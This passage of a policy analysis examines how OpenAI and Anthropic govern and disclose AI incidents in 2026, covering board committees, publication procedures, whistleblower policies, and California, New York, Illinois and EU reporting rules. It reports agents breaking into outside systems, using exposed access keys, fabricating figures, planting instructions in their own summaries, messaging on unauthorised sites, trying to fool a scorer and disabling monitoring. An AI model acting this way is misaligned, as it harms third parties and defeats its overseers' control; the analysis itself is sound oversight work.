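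Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief financial officer must now certify its reports and answer for its disclosure controls. Suppose Anthropic's security team found in its logs, as OpenAI's did in August 2026, that an agent had broken into a foreign government's health portal. The controls should bring the finding to senior managers quickly, at least so that they could decide whether it mattered to investors. Amodei would then be much less likely than Altman to meet that government's deputy prime minister without knowing about the breach. But at a company worth $1.5 trillion, the managers could reasonably decide that the breach was not material and file nothing.

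The company must also be careful with the word "could". Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that the offering documents warn that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That is an unusually frank warning to investors. But some smaller risks have already materialised. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests, and describing such break-ins only as something that might happen would repeat Yahoo's mistake.

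Listing also gives the people who handle incidents a more immediate interest in the share price. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares from the first day. An engineer who had found a serious incident that week could have lost money by insisting on disclosure. Insider trading law would forbid her to sell while she knew of a material incident that the public did not, which gives her some reason to want it disclosed, though she could also wait for the price to recover.

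The SEC has proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, so executives would certify reports twice a year instead of four times. It has also proposed lighter requirements for at least the first five years after a company goes public. These changes would not affect the four-day notice, but they would give a disclosure committee fewer fixed occasions to ask for bad news.

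OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a lower valuation than it had wanted in September.

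Until OpenAI lists its shares, it has no duty to file 8-Ks or to have its executives certify disclosure controls. It still may not deceive the people who buy its shares, because securities fraud law also covers private sales. The SEC used that law in 2018 against Theranos, a private company that had misled investors about its blood tests. But OpenAI can tell its investors about an incident in confidence, so a fund investing a billion dollars may hear about a break-in before the organisation whose server the agent entered. A listed company generally cannot give selected investors material news early, but that rule would not stop it from warning a victim or a regulator first.

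## What the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can decide about disclosure

OpenAI is not publicly traded, but it has made promises about safety to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who allowed it to reorganise in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation. In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public.

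Under one of these concessions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety or security questions, and not the cost to shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. If warning a victim counts as a safety question, a director who wanted to delay the warning until a funding round had closed would be breaking a promise to two attorneys general. Boeing's directors had no such restriction when they weighed production targets.

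However, the promise concerns decisions by directors, and staff seem to have handled much of OpenAI's disclosure in 2026. For example, the security team took 29 days to email Services Australia. The promise therefore keeps shareholders' interests out of a disclosure decision only if somebody brings that decision to the directors. OpenAI has also never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". It kept quiet about the German wiki because it treated misalignment as a research question. If research questions fall outside the promise, the directors could consider shareholders' interests when deciding whether to disclose them.

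### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Altman was one of the first members but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were the internet entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

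OpenAI's safety committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said its requests for more data had in practice delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Delaying a product costs money, so this is better evidence of real authority than a written charter. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long, and a company might readily accept a delay of a few days.

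Kolter is the only member of the Foundation's board who doesn't also sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but by September 2026 it had not named one. Instead, it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

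Directors who sit on both boards have the advantage of hearing about the company's plans and problems first-hand. But they have to change roles when they move from one meeting to the other, and OpenAI has promised annual training to help them do so. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the share price. It owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so bad news that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $20 billion that it could have given away.

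The committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, though it had hired several people to work on grants. Without staff, the committee's four members could read an incident report but would struggle to check it against the logs.

The committee's published powers do not include ordering the company to tell a victim or publish a report. It may have other powers, because OpenAI has not released the board resolution that defines its role. It can certainly block the release of a new model, and it could do so until the company had told everyone affected by the last one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its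 guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. If the committee asked to see this documentation, it would at least learn which incidents the company was investigating.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights, which are based on a contract, will remain in force after the company's planned stock market listing.

### How a case becomes public

The SSC has no stated role in the procedure that OpenAI announced on 16 September for publishing cases of misalignment. The procedure starts when an employee flags a case for the company to consider publishing. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

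Outlook India's *You Are Freed* describes the next steps in wording close to OpenAI's. Technical staff work out what happened and what remains uncertain, then decide whether to publish and which facts to share. They also check whether anyone outside the company needs a private warning first. Depending on how much work is left, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days or within twelve, or sets no deadline.

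Communications staff have no role in the steps Outlook India describes. This is an improvement on TEPCO, where a public relations employee passed a vice president a note about which words to avoid. But OpenAI's technical staff can keep control of the facts only if nobody rewrites their text afterwards, and the published steps do not include a final check by the person who investigated the case.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who wants to publish a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is better than nothing, but the appeal goes to the people responsible for launching products. The two employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring had already tried this route, and the executives put the release schedule first. If the appeal went to Kolter's committee instead, whoever decided it would at least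 not be responsible for the schedule.

Lawyers have the most influence over cases without a deadline. When an incident affects a third party, OpenAI's "security, legal, and responsible disclosure obligations" take precedence over the procedure. A court order or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software could be a good reason to wait, but a lawyer's fear of being sued is not an obligation and so doesn't fall under this exception. The company's own lawyers will usually judge what its legal obligations are, however. OpenAI could guard against abuse of the exception by naming the obligation whenever it delays a report, even if it had to leave out the details.

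According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident would have been on this slowest track. The Medicare breach presumably would have been too. In such cases the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, but its specific targets of six and twelve days mostly cover events that harmed nobody outside OpenAI. The procedure would have helped the moderator of the German wiki a little more, because OpenAI now intends to give advance notice to any third party that a report would identify, even if the model did not cross a security boundary.

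### The first six reports

OpenAI published six cases along with the new procedure. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work so that it could continue a long task. Researchers found 27 summaries into which it had inserted unrelated instructions, including one telling its future self that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. In another case, a model looking for a company's earnings searched GitHub for access keys that other people had exposed by accident and used them without permission. It still could not find the earnings figures, so it made them up.

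These reports are useful, and OpenAI had no legal duty to publish most of them, but they describe old incidents. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to a public website so that it could cite the file as a source. The public learned of it eleven months later. In April 2026, a group of agents put a workbook on the open internet despite instructions to use only local files, and the public learned of that five months later.

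The delays happened before the procedure existed, but they show where it could fail. The process starts when an employee flags a case, so if nobody flags it for ten months, OpenAI can still meet its target of publishing within six business days. General Motors' five-day deadline had much the same weakness. OpenAI could make such delays visible by including in every report the dates when the event happened, when someone first noticed it and when someone flagged it.

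OpenAI has, however, addressed its usual reason for waiting. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company as saying it wants to publish sooner "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behaviour". If the security team had applied this principle to the Medicare breach, it would have had little reason to spend a month validating the facts. But the procedure is voluntary and the flagging happens inside the company, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI misses a target.

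### What reaches the directors

OpenAI has separate incident response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity. It describes both briefly in its Frontier Governance Framework but has not published either. The framework has some legal force because OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking it, according to Not For Private Gain. But it mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and applies to models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it is debatable whether the framework covered them.

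For European purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of the most serious risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. This gives European regulators specific directors to question. But the models are built and tested in California, and a subsidiary's directors know only what the parent company tells them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the SSC's part in the company's current safety reviews. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from training to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by the SSC, wording that leaves the choice with management. Management has much less choice under a rule such as Boeing's, which sets a goal of telling directors about significant safety incidents within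 24 hours.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A director who wanted a frank view of the dangers would no longer have one obvious team to ask. However, spreading the work among the teams that build and run the models could make it more effective, since those teams see problems first.

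Employees can still raise a concern through OpenAI's Compliance team, but the company treats complaints about misconduct differently from those about AI safety. Someone who reports fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator and normally an update within 30 days, and Compliance may inform the board's audit committee. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The difference is partly reasonable, because fraud is a question of fact and safety staff often disagree in good faith. But an engineer who reports that an agent has entered a university's server is also reporting a fact, and should not have to wait longer for an answer than a colleague who reports a false expense claim.

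The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. But it was unclear to AIWI how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives, and whether employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond what the law already guarantees. AIWI also criticized the policy for giving employees who disagree with Compliance no way to appeal to the SSC, and for not promising regular reports to the directors on how the system is working. OpenAI may report to them regularly anyway. If it doesn't, the directors can't tell whether a quarter in which they hear of no problems means that there were none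 or that employees have stopped reporting them, the same doubt that Boeing's Speak Up statistics left.

Under European law, OpenAI's European staff may be able to go public lawfully about a serious problem if they have reported it internally or to an authority and nothing was done. Elsewhere, the company treats leaks to the press as misconduct.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC and two advisory bodies, the three asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and to keep its models' reasoning readable enough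 to monitor.

They believe that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The leaders did not say what the breach was. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they also did not say whether the three had been told.

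A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge whether these three did. Their colleagues may not know either, but they still have to decide how to behave. OpenAI's policy protects employees who report to the authorities, but an independent research group isn't an authority, even though it may understand the logs better than the police. A cautious engineer might now avoid outside experts altogether, even when the company would have gladly let her speak to them.

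The SSC is best placed to settle the matter. It could read the investigation without publishing it and then say whether it agreed with the dismissals. A short statement from Kolter would probably reassure OpenAI's staff more than a long one from the managers who made the decision.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove some of its directors, and under the original plan they would eventually choose a majority. In May 2025, the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, to the board. The trustees select their own successors, so a chief executive who disliked them could not simply replace them.

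Anthropic's trustees have less money at stake than OpenAI's Foundation, since they lose none when there is bad news about the company. But they are also less likely to learn of an incident. Under the 2023 arrangement, Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company, such as a major corporate transaction. An agent breaking into somebody's server is not an action by the company, and the published description doesn't require anyone to tell the trustees about it.

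If the trustees learned of an incident and thought the company was hiding it, they could ask the directors to act. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had appointed. The threat of replacement might be effective over a year, and directors who know about it may behave better, but it is poorly suited to getting a victim notified within days.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this option because the Trust was an experiment that might turn out badly. The trustees' independence therefore depends in part on whether shareholders accept how the trustees use it. Since November 2026, those shareholders have included anyone who buys the stock on Nasdaq.

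### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the drug industry's qualified person is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets stricter precautions for more dangerous models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

The May 2025 version of the policy let staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to one or more directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but kept the commitment to report non-compliance to the board. That commitment is firmer than OpenAI's, whose Compliance team passes concerns to the SSC "as appropriate". Anthropic has also published a separate policy on reporting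 breaches, though AIWI considered OpenAI's policy more comprehensive.

However, the officer reports breaches of Anthropic's own policy, and an incident can happen without one. The three Claude models that broke into real organisations did so during badly configured security tests. If the policy contained no rule about configuring such tests, the officer could truthfully tell the board that there had been no substantial non-compliance that quarter. A requirement to report specific events, such as any entry into an outside computer without permission, would be harder to avoid than a requirement to report breaches of the company's policy.

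Kaplan's seniority is useful because a founder can expect the chief executive to listen. But it also makes him an odd choice for an independent check, since he helps run the research he is supposed to restrain and a founder's wealth depends heavily on the share price. A drug company's qualified person is also an employee or contractor, but regulators have her phone number and may call at any hour. Anthropic could come closer to that arrangement by giving a deputy without a large shareholding the right to contact the directors and the Trust directly.

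Google DeepMind and Meta publish frameworks for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to inform government authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company lacks adequate safeguards against. That aim mainly concerns what models can do, and would not obviously cover a break-in that was already over. Neither company had published its internal whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. Founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes at both Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, so a director of either who insisted on disclosure against the founders' wishes could expect to lose the seat at the next election.

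### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 9 October, Financial Express reported OpenAI as saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks.

The idea resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An evaluator working inside the company could notice an alarm in the logs months before a journalist would hear of it. This could matter a great deal at OpenAI. According to The Business Times, the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a collection of software packages.

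The government pays nuclear inspectors and decides what they may publish, whereas an AI company's evaluators work under a contract with the company, and how much they can do about disclosure depends on its terms. If they need permission to look at an incident, management can steer them away from it. OpenAI's one-week limit on what METR and Redwood Research could study after the Hugging Face attack had this effect. If they need permission to publish, the chief executive can overrule them like any other adviser.

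The company has legitimate secrets, and its staff would soon stop talking openly around an evaluator who could publish anything at any time. A compromise would be to let evaluators take any incident to the board safety committee without asking management, and to publish a one-line notice if the committee did not respond within a fixed time. The notice could say that an incident had affected someone outside the company and that the evaluators disagreed with how the company was handling it. This would reveal no trade secrets but would embarrass the company enough to get the committee to respond. Evaluators would also need protection from losing their contract afterwards, such as a fixed term that only the committee could end.

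### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board formally controlled the whole business, owed no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting anybody. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but five days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, explained her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had not been told in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes were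 working.

In OpenAI's defense, its staff thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and few people expected it to become famous within a week. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or security were not behind Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, so, as with the inquiries at General Motors and Merck, readers cannot check the conclusions against the evidence.

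Another episode is closer to a disclosure decision. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it had set up with OpenAI. Hagey writes that management did not tell OpenAI's independent directors about this, even during a six-hour board meeting. They learned of it by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in the corridor on the way out.

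The crisis also showed that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use when directors cannot explain why they used it. The directors gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour. According to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal that some of their evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Without an explanation, employees and investors assumed the worst. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Most may have sincerely thought that the board was wrong, but many also had a lot of money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion and that sale was now in doubt. Toner and two of the other directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

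An OpenAI director who wanted to force a disclosure would still depend on managers for information, and would face employees and investors with far more to lose than in 2023. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could hold back a model without dismissing anyone, and could briefly explain why as long as the explanation did not expose the committee's source. It could also write to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have written commitments from OpenAI and own no shares in it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable commitments, so in a dispute with management they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen.

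## AI incident-reporting laws and the White House accord

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, one of the two officials to whom OpenAI made written safety commitments, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. He blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which long predate the AI industry, but not SB 53, the state's 2025 law regulating the most capable AI models.

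SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents, but it is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack was one of them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice with its own deadlines. These rules take some disclosure decisions away from companies, but fewer than the events of 2026 might suggest.

### California's SB 53

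SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The third is harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

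Nobody died at Hugging Face, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents used an unauthorised message board and aimed to fool the test's scorer, but a lawyer could argue that this is different from deceiving the developer about its controls. A stronger case came in early October. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even then, the law lets the company make the first judgement about whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

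A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the copy of the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. An engineer could write most of this in an hour, but the reasons may take longer because the company has to state in writing that its model did something the law treats as critical.

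Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. The moderator of the German wiki could have done so if they had known whose agents they were deleting.

The public learns little from these reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to describe an unrepaired weakness frankly, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ever filed a report about Hugging Face.

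The idea of compulsory reporting came partly from an expert group convened by the governor. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a system for reporting harmful events so that officials could monitor the effects of AI after its release. But many of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, while companies were training and testing models. SB 53 partly covers this earlier stage. Large developers must send the emergency office quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

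The law mostly lets companies choose their own internal arrangements. Large developers must publish a safety framework that specifies their internal governance structures, as the research institute Brookings explains, but the law leaves open who should decide whether an event is reportable. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework promised that its Safety and Security Committee would hear of every break-in within 24 hours, the state could therefore enforce that promise. The state could not enforce a promise that OpenAI left out, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible.

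SB 53 does give some employees a way to reach the directors. Large developers must let staff who work on the risk of critical incidents raise concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This partly addresses AIWI's complaint that OpenAI's policy did not promise the directors regular reports. But quarterly reporting can be slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and if an employee had raised a concern that day, the directors might not have seen it until November.

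### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act adopts some of California's key definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Reports must contain the same information as in California. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that only the state can enforce the act, so an organisation harmed by an unreported incident cannot sue under it.

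The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office may approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department is a sensible choice because it has since 2017 required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it has experience with initial reports written quickly.

New York's penalties are small. The bill its legislature first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text lowered these to $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be less than it spends on two days of searching.

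Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). The deadline falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also requires confidential channels for employees to raise concerns.

SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must then publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Since compliance includes reporting incidents, an auditor could compare the company's internal records with the reports it filed and ask why an event was missing. No one outside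 the company can easily do this in California or New York.

An Illinois auditor would still be checking compliance with a narrow reporting duty, so if the company's logs contained something like the German wiki, the auditor might correctly conclude that the company did not have to report it. The company also pays the auditor, and redactions could remove the passage that outsiders most want to read. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement may reflect a sincere wish for outside checks, though a company could also support the law because it requires little beyond what the company already does.

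### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to Constantin. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, not to the public.

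These deadlines apply to a first report. The company must then update it at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. American nuclear operators report in much the same two stages.

The code is also the most detailed on who inside the company is responsible. Signatories must assign the oversight, day-to-day management and independent checking of serious risks to particular people or bodies, and give them enough staff, money and information. The code suggests a board committee for oversight and an internal auditor for the checking. Companies are also supposed to remind staff every year how to report concerns. These provisions don't specify who decides on disclosure, but they should at least prevent a repeat of July, when OpenAI found it needed to clarify who could make such decisions.

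OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, four days after its agents first wrote to the German wiki. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy both the European code and SB 53. The European code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act. Fines under the act for these models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million, which would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine from New York.

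The rules compare as follows:

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public can see | What the company must do internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or catastrophe, or deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | The company's safety framework and, from 2027, an anonymous yearly summary of incidents | Describe its governance in the framework and share staff concerns with directors every quarter |
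| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The company's safety plan | Explain in the plan how it handles serious risks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | State emergency agency and attorney general | The safety framework and a redacted audit report | Describe its governance, hire an outside auditor every year and offer staff confidential channels |
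| European code | Serious harm, disruption of infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the event | AI Office and national authorities | Nothing from the incident report | Assign oversight, management and checking of serious risks, up to the board |

### Misbehaviour without a victim

The German wiki episode fits none of these definitions well. The agents injured no one, and the damage was mostly a moderator's wasted time. As Constantin noted, the European code's deadlines do not cover it. The rule on deception comes closest in the American laws, but to apply it, a regulator would have to show that the agents materially raised the risk of a catastrophe by sharing tips about a web-research task.

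Misbehaviour that does no harm can still be a useful warning. The agents stopped editing the wiki on 22 June, and 19 days later other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, agents had been passing messages to each other in places where nobody had authorised them to. A regulator that heard about the wiki in June could have asked whether agents were doing this elsewhere, though it might not have acted on the answer. OpenAI's own responders had seen similar behaviour and allowed testing to continue.

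The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the American laws too, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that it raised the risk of a catastrophe. It is more likely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. The code's five-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, would have fallen on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But OpenAI would have sent that report to Brussels. None of the four sets of rules requires a company to tell the organisation whose computers its agent has entered.

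### Known reports and penalties

The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. No other report to a regulator about these three OpenAI incidents under any of these rules is publicly known, though OpenAI may have filed others in California, where reports are confidential. No fine for failing to report an incident under SB 53 or the European rules has become public, and New York and Illinois cannot impose fines until their laws take effect.

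Bonta has had to seek information by subpoena. His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, in a passage of the complaint first reported by CyberScoop. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says that it has notified the affected organisations and published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

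California's reporting law, SB 53, does not require a company to report every loss of control, so Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI could both be right. SB 53 may not have given Bonta a usable account of even the year's best-known AI incidents, and OpenAI may still have disclosed more than the law required.

### What companies and governments have asked for

The Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* on 12 May 2026, before the wiki became public. The forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, tied to specific thresholds or types of harm, and would leave most near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with reports, and that companies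 will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

The forum's members agreed in March 2025 to voluntarily share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete security improvements. But the exchange has so far been a pilot among the member companies. It gives governments no right to information, and it would not have helped the wiki's moderator or Services Australia.

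The forum also asks for deadlines that "allow for thorough analysis". That request is reasonable if a regulator expects the first report to explain the incident's cause, which investigators may not know for weeks. But California requires only a short and plain statement, and the European code lets companies add the analysis later.

The worry about volume deserves more weight, because a rule requiring OpenAI to report every unexpected action by its agents would produce too many reports to be useful. A regulator could instead list a few easily recognised events, such as an agent entering an outside computer without permission or posting on a public website against its instructions. The second example would cover the wiki incident. Nuclear regulators already use such lists.

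On 13 October, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a specific deadline. He thought each government should choose its own deadline but wanted common standards for reporting, similar to those for software flaws.

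Lehane's position is reasonable, because companies should not write the law that governs them, but OpenAI could still adopt a deadline for warning victims while it waits. It has already set its own targets for publishing simple cases of misalignment.

OpenAI is also working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols, which could inform Australia's planned legislation. Australia's current data breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, and in the Medicare case that organisation was the victim. New legislation could close this gap by requiring a company whose agent breaks into another organisation's systems to notify that organisation.

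The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The White House accord

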